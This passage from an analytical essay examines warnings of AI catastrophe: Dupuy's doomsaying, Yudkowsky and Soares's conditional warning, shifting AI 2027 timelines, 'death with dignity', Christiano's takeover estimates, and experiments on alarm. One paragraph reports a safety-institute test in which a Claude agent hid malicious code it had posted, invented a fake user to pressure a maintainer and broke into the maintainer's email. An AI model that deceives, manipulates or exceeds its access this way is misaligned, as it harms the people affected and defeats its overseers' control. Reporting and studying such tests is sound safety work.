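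The idea comes from the theory of nuclear deterrence. The strategist Bernard Brodie argued that deterrence works so well partly because nobody can be sure that it will work. Each side knows that an accident could start a nuclear war, so each takes great care to prevent accidents. In *The War That Must Not Occur*, Dupuy (2023) returned to the subject of nuclear weapons and argued that once a major catastrophe appears possible, we must assume that it will occur.

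Gillouard has two objections. The first is that the method suits disasters that a single mistake could set off, such as a nuclear accident, whereas global warming comes from the daily running of whole economies, so there is no single error to postpone. AI fits Dupuy's theory better than the climate does, since advocates fear that one company will one day cause the catastrophe by training a single system. The second objection is that someone who hears that the catastrophe is coming but can be postponed indefinitely will again imagine two possible futures, one with the catastrophe and one without, and hope for the second, which is the way of thinking Dupuy wanted to remove.

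The philosopher and psychoanalyst Pierre-Henri Castel also finds Dupuy's reasoning too sophisticated to convince anyone, and in a 2018 essay he instead treated the end of humanity as certain. He assumed that less time separates him from the last human being than from Christopher Columbus. But people who accept this premise can no longer try to save humanity and can only decide how to behave in the time left.

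Dupuy's theory also raises a problem of candour. The economist Serge Latouche describes it as a method of governing, meant to make people prudent about major technological risks. A government that openly adopted it would be telling citizens to regard a disaster as certain because that belief is useful. Citizens who understood this would have good reason to discount the next announcement, even one based on strong evidence.

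### A warning in the form of a condition

Yudkowsky and Soares treat the future as fixed only if somebody builds a superintelligence. The title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shortens a sentence that Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education site at the University of Texas, quotes in full. In the full version, they claim that if any group, anywhere, builds a superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and current understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They have almost no doubt that this would happen, but they think people can still stop anyone from building one, so they write that "the situation is not hopeless".

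This form produces urgency by ordinary arithmetic:

risk of extinction from superintelligence = chance that someone builds it × chance that everyone dies if someone does

The surer people are that the machine would kill everyone if built, the more reason they have to stop anyone from building it. If they put that chance at 99%, each percentage point off the chance that it gets built lowers the overall risk by 0.99 points, which prevents about 79 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. If they put it at 10%, the same reduction prevents 8 million.

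The conditional form also avoids the Jonah paradox. If governments prevent everyone from building superintelligence, humanity's survival does not contradict the warning. Jonah would have kept his reputation if he had said that Nineveh would fall unless its people repented. A successful conditional warning requires only that the catastrophe could have happened, and Dupuy himself wrote that when a catastrophe does not occur, "it will forever remain true that it could have taken place". *Reasoning the Disaster* (Simmons, 2016) uses that line as an epigraph.

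Another advantage is that the condition specifies the act to prevent. Legislators can at least draft and debate a ban on building superintelligence, but they would struggle to turn the permanent vigilance Dupuy asks for into a law.

The conditional lacks the pressure that Dupuy wanted to create. Readers can accept it and still feel safe, because they assume that nobody will build such a machine soon, or that the techniques will have improved by then. Yudkowsky and Soares respond to this complacency in a chapter called "I Don't Want to Be Alarmist", where they describe cases in which people minimized or ignored a catastrophic risk, including Chernobyl and the Titanic. They argue that when people in authority insist that a disaster cannot happen, others find it hard to believe in it even after it has begun. Bergson reported something very similar about 1914.

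The chapter also explains why AI researchers might deceive themselves. They stand to gain money and fame, and scientists in a young field are often too optimistic. Ethics Unwrapped felt unable to judge whether superintelligence would kill everyone, but it agreed with this explanation. It added that companies that have already spent billions are reluctant to stop, and that people can picture a lost job far more easily than an attack by a machine that does not yet exist.

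The historical cases show that people can ignore a sound warning, but not that the present warning is sound. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* collects warnings that proved wrong. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilization in the next war. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation and collapse within the 1970s. To learn from history how far to trust a new warning, we would need a list of all comparable warnings, including the forgotten ones, and neither side has one.

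We could learn little about extinction even from a complete list of warnings. Every extinction warning on it would be one that had not come true, however common such dangers are, because nobody would have survived to record one that had. Warnings about smaller disasters are more informative because people survive to count both those that came true and those that did not.

### What became of the dates

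Critics can test a warning more directly if it has a date. Yves Cochet's forecast had three stages. The first was a possible collapse from 2020, which nothing could refute. The second was a probable collapse in 2025, but that year ended without one, and banks, water companies and supermarkets are still operating.

How much this counts against Cochet depends on what he meant by "probable". If he meant a 60% chance of collapse by the end of 2025, he allowed a 40% chance of no collapse, whereas a sceptic might have allowed 98%. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now give Cochet's view a weight of 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.98), or about 29%. This lowers his credibility but does not refute him. His third stage, a certain collapse around 2030, is a stricter test because the absence of a collapse would refute it, though he allowed an unspecified margin of a few years.

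If 2030 also passes without a collapse, Cochet cannot use Jonas's defence that the warning worked. That defence applies to people who warn of a disaster that others then avert, and Cochet believes that governments can do nothing to avert this one. If industrial society is still running in 2040, he will have been wrong about the date or about the collapse itself.

AI forecasters have published far more detailed dates and revised them often. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario of AI development up to and beyond the end of 2027, with one ending in which the race continues and another in which it slows down. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He and his co-authors said they aimed for predictive accuracy rather than exhortation, but they also hoped to start a conversation about how to steer towards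 a better future.

Kokotajlo had some standing as a forecaster. In 2021 he wrote a blog post describing the next five years of AI. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who did not check the date could have taken the post for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history".

The title *AI 2027* misled many people. Its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for advanced AI to arrive, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later. The two measures differ because AI could arrive many years after 2027 but not many years before. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the medians that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland held over the years for artificial general intelligence. By this they mean AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every task.

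| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Late 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model, the *AI Futures Model*, which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its old one had. Newspapers reported that a leading expert had postponed the possible destruction of humanity. Several compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a median from the new one, which made the change look larger than it was.

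In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) then checked their scenario against events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. For example, they had predicted that the best AI would solve 85% of a well-known set of programming problems by mid-2025, and it solved 74.5%. But OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted.

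The forecast dates moved closer again during 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's timelines slightly. The largest change came on 10 November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

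Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the boldest of their model's forecasts had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. The forecasters all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

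Others were also reconsidering their dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also notes that there are many sceptics.

The forecasters have moved their dates in both directions, explained why, and published their own errors, unlike a sect that postpones the end of the world every time it fails to come. But their median moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and a forecast of superhuman researchers in 2027 followed within a year, so these forecasts are a poor basis for planning one's life around a particular year. The forecasters also believed that something they had thought very unlikely in August had happened by November.

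Most of these dates are forecasts of when AI will reach a certain ability, not of when anyone will die, and the danger depends on what happens after that. If 2028 begins without a superhuman AI researcher, the November forecast will have been wrong, but the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone will be no weaker.

Yudkowsky once predicted confidently how long superhuman AI would take, but he now refuses to. "What is this obsession with timelines?" he asked a New York Times reporter, in a profile that DT Next ran as *DoomsdAI*. If the probability is large and you don't know when it will happen, he said, "deal with it". His refusal is consistent with his warning, which is conditional and contains no date. It also means that he can't be proved wrong by a date passing, which is one of the few tests that people who cannot follow the technical argument can apply.

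### Telling a false alarm from a successful warning

An engineer tells a town in January that its dam will burst by May unless the town lowers the water in the reservoir. In June the dam is still standing. If the town lowered the water and inspectors found a deep crack, the warning probably worked. If the town did nothing, the water stayed high and the wall turned out to be sound, the warning was a false alarm. If the water stayed high and the wall has a growing crack, the engineer was right about the danger but wrong about the timing. If a dry winter kept the water low, the prediction remains untested.

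The townspeople can tell these cases apart only if the engineer said in January what would count as bursting, how likely that was by May, which water level would be safe, and what an inspector should find in the wall if the danger was real. Without the last two details, the engineer and the critics can each explain any outcome afterwards.

A Palladium article includes pollution among the apocalypses that failed to arrive and credits the normal operation of industry with solving the problem, but it also says that most wealthy countries made the necessary improvements compulsory in the 1970s. Factories fitted filters and changed how they handled waste, the smog cleared, and manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. At least some of those who raised the alarm can therefore claim success, even if others exaggerated.

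Baldwin warned that bombers would wipe out European civilization in the next war, but his warning did not prevent that war. He was right about the kind of danger, since bombers devastated London, Dresden and Tokyo. But the war killed about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century, and European civilization survived.

Predictions of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cause worldwide famine, remain untested as a whole because nobody has fought a nuclear war since the models appeared. Researchers can test individual steps, however. Palladium points out that smoke from the burning oil wells of the 1991 Gulf War did not rise as high as some had predicted. This is evidence against one step in the argument, though smoke from burning cities may behave differently from smoke from oil fires.

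The AI Futures Project's November forecast does fairly well by the engineer's standard. It defines the milestone, gives a year, calls the outcome likely and states a condition. If governments impose a long pause and no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, the forecast has not failed. But the condition is vague about what counts as a "substantial" slowdown, so after a small one both sides could claim to have been right.

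Company forecasts can be harder to judge. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects Anthropic's prediction to be clearly false by mid-2027, but says it is unclear whether the company meant that AGI by early 2027 was more likely than not. Judging such forecasts could also take longer if companies keep their most powerful systems where outsiders cannot examine them.

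AI risk advocates have argued among themselves about when to reconsider. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post written before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, proposed that advocates should seriously rethink their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels "basically like it does today". One reply objected that most people its writer knew with short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so being alive and well in 2028 would prove little. That is a fair objection to the date, but the proposal was sensible in principle. Anyone who rejects 2028 can name a later year and say what would change their mind by then.

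A superintelligence built with methods like today's that left humanity alive would refute the claim that superintelligence kills everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares would have to say in advance which improvements in technique would make a system too different from today's to count, or they could explain away humanity's survival. If a treaty stops the work, as they hope, nobody will run that experiment, and the evidence will have to come from weaker systems, for example from whether safety methods that work on one generation still work on the next, more capable one. Advocates who want credit for a successful warning should therefore publish now what they expect such tests to find, and which results would persuade them that superintelligence was safe to build.

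## Treating doom as nearly certain, and the answers to it

Unlike most people who warn of a catastrophe, Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens treated collapse as certain in 2015, and Eliezer Yudkowsky treated doom from AI as almost certain in 2022. All three still wanted their readers to act, and thought people would act better once they stopped hoping for an easy escape.

### Certain, and therefore not tragic

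In *Comment tout peut s'effondrer*, Servigne and Stevens write that collapse is certain, and that its certainty keeps it from being tragic because people who accept it can soften its consequences. A town that expects its supermarkets to close can plant vegetables and dig wells beforehand.

Servigne and Stevens think that too many grave crises are building up at once for anyone to organize a smooth transition. A reviewer for La Vie des idées (2015) concluded that they were predicting an inevitable future rather than describing a possible one. The reviewer thought a collapse possible and surely probable, but not certain. Servigne and Stevens had written that anyone who accused them of pessimism would have to prove concretely where they were wrong. That asks too much of their critics, because someone who doubts that a collapse is certain has to show only that things could turn out otherwise.

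Preparing for a collapse does not require certainty either. Suppose a village can spend 10,000 euros on a well and a food store that would prevent 100,000 euros of losses in a collapse. On average, the spending pays off if a collapse is more than 10% likely. Certainty does give the village a reason to stop trying to prevent the collapse, since that effort would be wasted and could go into the well instead. If Servigne and Stevens are wrong, their mistake does harm by discouraging efforts that might prevent a collapse.

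In their later book *Another End of the World Is Possible*, published in French in 2018 and since translated into English, Servigne, Stevens and Chapelle treat survival as only a first step. They discuss "rough-weather networks" and ask whether people might even manage a "happy collapse".

### Death with dignity

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced in a blog post that MIRI had a new strategy, "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem or even try very hard. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes him calling survival "unattainable".

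Yudkowsky imagined a researcher at Google DeepMind who sees signs that an AI may be planning to deceive its makers. The managers ask what they can do, and nobody knows. They carry on because the evidence is inconclusive and their rivals are close behind. He added that even if DeepMind and Anthropic stopped, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world about a year later.

The date made readers wonder whether Yudkowsky was joking. According to a later comment that he and Soares endorsed, the April Fool's joke was limited to the title and a closing answer in which he pretended that the whole post was a joke. MIRI had not adopted a policy of dying.

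Yudkowsky wanted to solve a problem of motivation. If humanity's chance of survival is minute, doubling it leaves it minute, and people who see no progress stop working. He therefore proposed to measure progress in "dignity", which he defined as the logarithm of the odds of survival. If *p* is the probability that humanity survives:

odds of survival = p ÷ (1 − p)

log-odds of survival = log₂(odds of survival)

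Doubling the odds of survival adds one to the base-2 log-odds, and Yudkowsky calls this gain one bit. If the chance of survival is 1%, the odds are 1 to 99, and one bit makes them 2 to 99, a chance of about 2%. At 50%, the odds are 1 to 1, and one bit makes them 2 to 1, a chance of about 67%.

| Chance of survival | Chance after gaining one bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.5 |
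| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |

Each doubling of the odds of survival counts as one bit, and bits can be added together. Eight projects that each doubled the odds would raise a 0.5% chance of survival to 56%, although the first would seem to achieve almost nothing. Measuring progress in bits gives people who think the chance is very low a reason to do that first project.

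Counting bits is a poor guide to choosing between projects, however, as some readers of the post noticed. Suppose you think humanity's chance of survival is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. One project would add one bit, but only if the true figure is 1%. Another would add half a bit, but only if it is 50%. Measured in bits, the first project is twice as good. But it raises the chance of survival by only about half a percentage point on average, while the second raises it by more than four points, so the second is better for anyone who cares about people surviving.

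Yudkowsky distrusts this reasoning because people use it to justify one comfortable assumption after another. They assume that things are easier than they look, since otherwise all is lost anyway, and do the same when the next difficulty comes up. After three assumptions that are each 20% likely, they are planning for a world that has less than a 1% chance of being real.

Yudkowsky does not recommend accepting death. When an imaginary questioner in the post asks whether dignity means giving up a hopeless fight, he answers that giving up would not improve the odds. He also refuses to cheer people up with lies, because nobody could work with misled people if an unexpected chance appeared. His measure of dignity makes sense only if people can change the odds. The word "unattainable" is fatalistic if read literally, but he uses it for a very small chance that he has rounded down to zero.

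The post offers some evidence for critics who say such beliefs sap people's energy. Yudkowsky wrote that he had worked hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely, had partly burned himself out, and was now trying a little less hard. The table suggests a good reason for this, since a bit gained near 50% saves far more people than a bit gained near zero, although his own measure was supposed to make every bit count the same.

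### From dignity to a worldwide halt

A year later, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky called on governments to shut down the development of advanced AI. MIRI reorganized around that demand and put policy and public communication ahead of technical research on alignment. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) wrote that the objective was to convince the major powers to stop the most advanced AI work worldwide, and that nothing less would keep misaligned AI from destroying humanity.

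A worldwide halt addresses the problem in Yudkowsky's story about DeepMind, because a treaty binding every company would leave no competitor to continue the work. MIRI had therefore found a remedy to campaign for, though it was no more optimistic than before about what would happen if nobody adopted it.

*The AI doomers are getting doomier*, published in The Atlantic in August 2025, reported on the advocates' growing fatalism. By then, Soares was spending more time on raising awareness than on research. In the article, he compared the companies' safety measures to seat belts in a car heading for a cliff. He used the same image of a car in an interview for a Vox article, *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, to explain why he disliked even the word "risk". He said that people in such a car stop it rather than discuss "gravity risk".

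Soares told Vox that the chance of catastrophe was "above 95 percent". The article also gives Yudkowsky's figure of 99.5%, which he had apparently offered elsewhere. Kraus traces it to a conversation with Kevin Roose of The New York Times, in which Yudkowsky gave it as Roose's own chance of being killed by AI. Like Yudkowsky's other estimates, it assumes that nobody stops the race.

The advocates then had a bad few months. OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people when it came out that August, and investors began to worry about a bubble. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes the advocates as on the defensive but still convinced. In March 2026 Soares gave an interview for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, whose hosts observed that everyone else had moved on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties.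 Near-certainty did not make these speakers give up when fewer people were listening, whatever its effect on listeners.

### A coin flip

Paul Christiano has become much more alarmed but does not treat doom as certain. He developed a widely used method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, heads the Alignment Research Center, and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026. That November he gave a series of lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years".

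Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as they can. He hoped governments would slow them down, but thought the risk would still be exceptionally high if they did. The following week he said on a podcast that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

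He also told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. The subtitle of Wells's article turns this into the stronger claim that AI will probably kill most of us. No single disease kills half of all people, so even your most likely cause of death can be much more likely not to kill you.

In an earlier interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the overall risk of catastrophe at about 10% and guessed that much better preparation might halve it. He thought one more person working on the problem could easily contribute a thousandth of that improvement, or one chance in 20,000 of preventing the catastrophe. With eight billion people alive, that comes to 400,000 expected lives saved, so the work looked worthwhile even at his earlier, lower estimate of the risk.

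Someone who puts the chance of doom at 50% and someone who puts it at 95% both have good reason to want a slowdown, but they disagree about its purpose. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms for now because their security is too weak to prevent theft. If the companies had to slow down later, a thief could race ahead with their methods. He thinks better security would take at least months, possibly six to twelve. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence, and hopes that AI systems will work out the solution as they rapidly improve. Yudkowsky and Soares think that any AI able to do this would already be too dangerous to trust. A one-year pause could make Christiano's plan much safer, but on their view it would only delay catastrophe by a year.

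### Playing to your outs

Some people who accepted Yudkowsky's odds strongly disliked his slogan about dying with dignity. Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, took an alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind and only tries to limit the damage will almost always lose. A good player looks for "outs", the cards that could still turn the game around, and plays as though one of them will come.

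Ladish thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's with a different state of mind. "Dying with dignity" made him think of terminally ill patients who are peaceful and no longer fighting, whereas a card player can know that defeat is likely and still remain alert until the last turn. He was sure that Yudkowsky's phrase was bad for his own motivation but much less sure about other people's, though he mentioned a leading alignment researcher who had lost some motivation after hearing Yudkowsky repeatedly explain why every plan would fail.

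Ladish's readers objected that a card player knows which cards are in the deck, while nobody has such a list for AI. People may therefore mistake a hopeless plan for an out, or ruin somebody else's chance while pursuing their own. One reader expected that a hundred people pursuing their own outs without common leadership would work at cross-purposes. Ladish agreed that finding real outs is very hard. He admitted that he knew of none, and said that people without any should start by looking for some.

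That concession removes most of the card-game analogy from his advice, but part of the advice is still useful. Ladish thought too few people were even trying to come up with good plans, and a slogan about dying is unlikely to recruit more. Different people may need different slogans, but that is a question of psychology and has no bearing on whether the odds are as bad as both men assumed.

### Are the odds that bad?

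Christiano answered that question in June 2022, after Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect doom. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he agrees with much of it. He thinks AI systems could seize power abruptly, that people may never agree on the danger until it arrives, and that humanity can fail even very basic tests. In 2019 he had given humanity a 50% chance of rising to a challenge like this one, and the pandemic had lowered his confidence. He also thinks people who see the situation as doomed should try to improve the log-odds rather than bet on one lucky escape.

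Christiano's main disagreement with Yudkowsky is about learning from mistakes. Both think humanity must get alignment right the first time an AI is able to take over. Yudkowsky often writes as if researchers could therefore learn nothing useful beforehand, but Christiano expects them to learn a great deal from experiments on weaker systems. He also expects AI to improve gradually, so that it will speed up alignment research before it can overpower everyone. And he thinks Yudkowsky treats MIRI's failure to solve alignment as stronger evidence of the problem's difficulty than it is, because very few people had worked on it and MIRI would probably also have failed at most of the problems that established sciences routinely solve.

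Christiano adds that there are many ways to succeed. If five independent approaches to alignment each have a 15% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. But if all five require people to recognize a correct solution when an AI proposes it, and there is only a 10% chance that people can do this, the chance of success is at most 10%. Yudkowsky and Soares believe there is a shared obstacle of this kind, and Kraus quotes their claim that humans "simply can't tell" which proposed solutions are right. Christiano replies that in almost every field of research, checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

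Kraus, who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for Lawfare, thinks its conclusion depends on three questions that the authors have not settled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds one. If extinction requires the pessimistic answer to all three, a 95% chance of extinction requires each answer to be about 98% likely, given the others (0.983³ ≈ 0.95). If each is 80% likely, the chance of extinction is 51%.

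This calculation can mislead, because survival also requires several things to go right. If ten companies each build a superintelligence and each has a 90% chance of doing it safely, the chance that all ten succeed is 35%. Anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. But the calculation shows how sure Yudkowsky and Soares must be of their answers, and they rely on analogies for much of that confidence.

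They compare alignment to building space probes, whose faults often appear only after launch, and AI training to evolution, which shaped humans to survive and reproduce but left them craving ice cream. Kraus points out that no engineer could pause evolution, test the results and make changes. Christiano prefers a comparison with animal breeding. He expects that people bred for friendliness would be friendly across the present range of human behaviour, though the breeding might fail to produce friendliness in minds far beyond ours. These comparisons make the danger plausible, but none of them can support a figure as precise as 99.5%.

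Events in 2026 bear on part of this dispute. In his Toronto lectures, Christiano described a test of Anthropic's Claude by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub and then had to get past the project's maintainer. It hid what it had done, invented a second user to pressure the maintainer, and broke into the maintainer's email.

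Researchers can study behaviour like this while they are still able to stop it, as Christiano predicted. In the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, nobody ever suspects that an AI is behind the cyberattacks and the plague. That now looks less realistic, because investigators traced several attacks to AI agents in 2026. But investigators can trace an attack without learning how to align the agents. Gibbs (2026) recalls in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* that when Christiano joined OpenAI's board, he wrote that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. So far, the response to the warnings has been about as weak as Yudkowsky expected.

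The Vox reviewer found it hard to weigh the case for doom against the view that AI is an ordinary technology, because the two views alternated like the rabbit and the duck in the well-known drawing. The reviewer concluded that these were worldviews, in which assumptions, evidence and values support one another, so that a faulty part is hard to spot from outside. Yudkowsky's values include an unusual hope that people will eventually build superintelligence, which he sees as the only way for humanity to settle the galaxies. But someone can reject that hope and still believe that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, and a worldview can be correct. The reviewer's observation is a good reason to examine each part separately, as Christiano and Kraus do.

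Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that no evidence could count against the argument for doom. They have a stake in the matter, since they run an AI company, Mechanize, and begin by acknowledging that critics accuse them of destroying the world. But Yudkowsky's estimate of 99.5% makes their objection pressing. Bad news could raise that estimate by at most half a percentage point, so any discovery that changed it much would have to be good news.

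An estimate also has to allow for mistakes in the reasoning behind it. In *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech for a winter solstice gathering, Daniel Speyer distinguishes the odds according to our best model from the odds all things considered, because there is still much we don't know about the future. Suppose a model gives a 99.5% chance of doom, you are 80% confident in the model, and you would put the chance at 50% if the model were wrong. Your overall estimate should be 0.8 × 99.5% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 90%. To stay above 95%, you would need to be more than 90% confident in the model.

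In the dignity post, Yudkowsky answers that when engineers are wrong about a rocket, it usually explodes sooner than they expected and seldom flies better. So he would reject the 50% and say that a world in which he is wrong about AI is probably just as deadly. That is a fair warning to anyone who expects a surprise to save them. But a rocket engineer who already expects a 99.5% chance of an explosion could be far too pessimistic and only slightly too optimistic.

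These objections count against treating doom as nearly certain, but much less against treating it as likely. A reader who accepts all of them might still put the odds of doom at about even, as Christiano does.

### Nothing left to lose

Someone who believes that everyone is about to die may conclude that no action is too extreme. Ladish's readers raised this danger because a desperate plan can easily look like an out. One of them wrote that doing enormous damage is much easier than solving alignment, so it would not take many people to outweigh all the good that the advice did. Ladish called most violent plans stupid and unlikely to work, and said that people drawn to them tend to be bad at carrying them out. He gave the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo as an example. Even so, the sect killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

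Yudkowsky argued that near-certain doom does not justify crime, because there is no reason to commit a crime that would not save the world. He implied that he would not give up his ethics even to avoid failure. He compared people who consider such crimes to someone who thinks that robbing a bank for the poor would do good, and who forgets what happens to a society where people rob banks. He called himself a relatively safe person to stand next to while the world was ending. When his imaginary questioner asked about some of his admirers, he was less reassuring and said that he had failed to teach them what he knew.

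The weakness of this argument is that it depends on violence being useless. One reader replied that people should break moral rules if doing so improved the odds of survival even slightly. Others answered that people are very bad at judging such tiny improvements and often mistake a harmful act for a helpful one. They are right, and this is also a reason to want a firmer rule that forbids killing people even if someone calculates that it might help.

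The call for a shutdown raised the same worry about governments. The Vox reviewer summarizes Yudkowsky and Soares's position as stopping all work on superintelligence, by bombing data centres if necessary. In the forum discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a reader described the position more carefully, saying that Yudkowsky wanted governments to adopt clear policies that might include a strike on a "rogue datacenter", and was not asking for any strike at the time. Another reader cited the dignity post to explain why a treaty backed by force did not license private individuals to take extreme action. States already back some treaties with threats, and other states can see the threats and negotiate. But a government that put the chance of extinction at 99.5% might accept a high risk of nuclear war to enforce such a treaty, so it matters a good deal whether that figure is right.

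### What acceptance can do when nobody survives

Collapsologists have given up on preventing the collapse and try to reduce the harm it does. They still have plenty to do, because some people will survive, and what people do now can affect how many survive and how they treat each other.

Human extinction would leave nobody to help. In the scenario *AI 2027*, drones hunt down the last survivors of a biological attack, including people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

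Accepting doom is therefore a much worse gamble with AI than with societal collapse. A family that prepares for a collapse that never comes still has a garden and friendly neighbours, which will help in a flood. People who accept an extinction they could have helped prevent give up the only remedy. If extinction was certain, they gain only some peace of mind.

Mourning is also different for people who expect extinction rather than collapse. Servigne and his co-authors compared humanity to a patient with an incurable disease, a comparison that suits extinction better because the patient dies. But dying people often find comfort in what will outlast them, such as their children or their work, and someone who expects everyone to die at once lacks that comfort.

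Some of Yudkowsky's readers did mourn. One wrote that the dignity post had brought them to tears, and suggested that somebody offer guidance on coping with it. Others mourned together at Secular Solstice, where the speaker in *Dying Outside Part 2* recalled the year when people began to talk about death with dignity, and told the story of Hal Finney, a computer scientist whose body was frozen after his death in 2014. Prediction markets had given Finney a 6% chance of being revived, and the speaker hoped he would get his party at the end of the universe. The speaker was mourning a friend while still hoping he would be revived, whereas collapsologists mourn so that they can let go of industrial society and build something else.

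Adaptation might still be useful if AI systems took over but some people survived. Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and in which a person could no more stop them than stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people, though not necessarily everyone, would die during the takeover or soon afterwards, perhaps because the survivors could not keep their surroundings habitable.

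In that world, people who knew how to grow food and purify water might live longer than those who did not, but they would still be much worse off than the survivors Servigne has in mind. A village that feeds itself after a collapse can make its own laws because the state has gone. The same village would last after a takeover only as long as it did not get in the way of the AI systems, which would hold more power than any state ever had.

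## What experiments and surveys show about the effects of alarm

Researchers can test whether warnings more often lead people to give up or to act by giving a warning to some people, chosen at random, and comparing them with people who did not get it. A few have done this with warnings about AI, and many more with messages about climate change.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

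Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the suspicion that people who hear about extinction risk from AI care less about the harm it already does. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all in the United States except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Each person in the main groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read only about AI as a threat to humanity, another only about present harms such as biased decisions and misinformation, and a third only about benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in tone.

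Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The headlines about extinction did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They had these effects on how people rated present harms:

| Rating of present harms | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
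|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the +0.18 in the first experiment is statistically solid, and it is the opposite of what distraction would produce. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, so they applied a stricter one. The drop of 0.42 in the second experiment narrowly missed the stricter threshold and is the best evidence in the study for the critics' suspicion. But it did not recur in the third experiment, which had more participants and asked each of them about every harm on the list instead of one of each kind. People who had just read about extinction still considered present harms more likely.

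These experiments measured concern, and people can worry about extinction and biased hiring software at the same time. But newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time, so one subject can push out another even if readers stay worried about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the question of effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. To settle the open question, researchers would have to count articles, grants or bills about present harms before and after a surge of talk about extinction.

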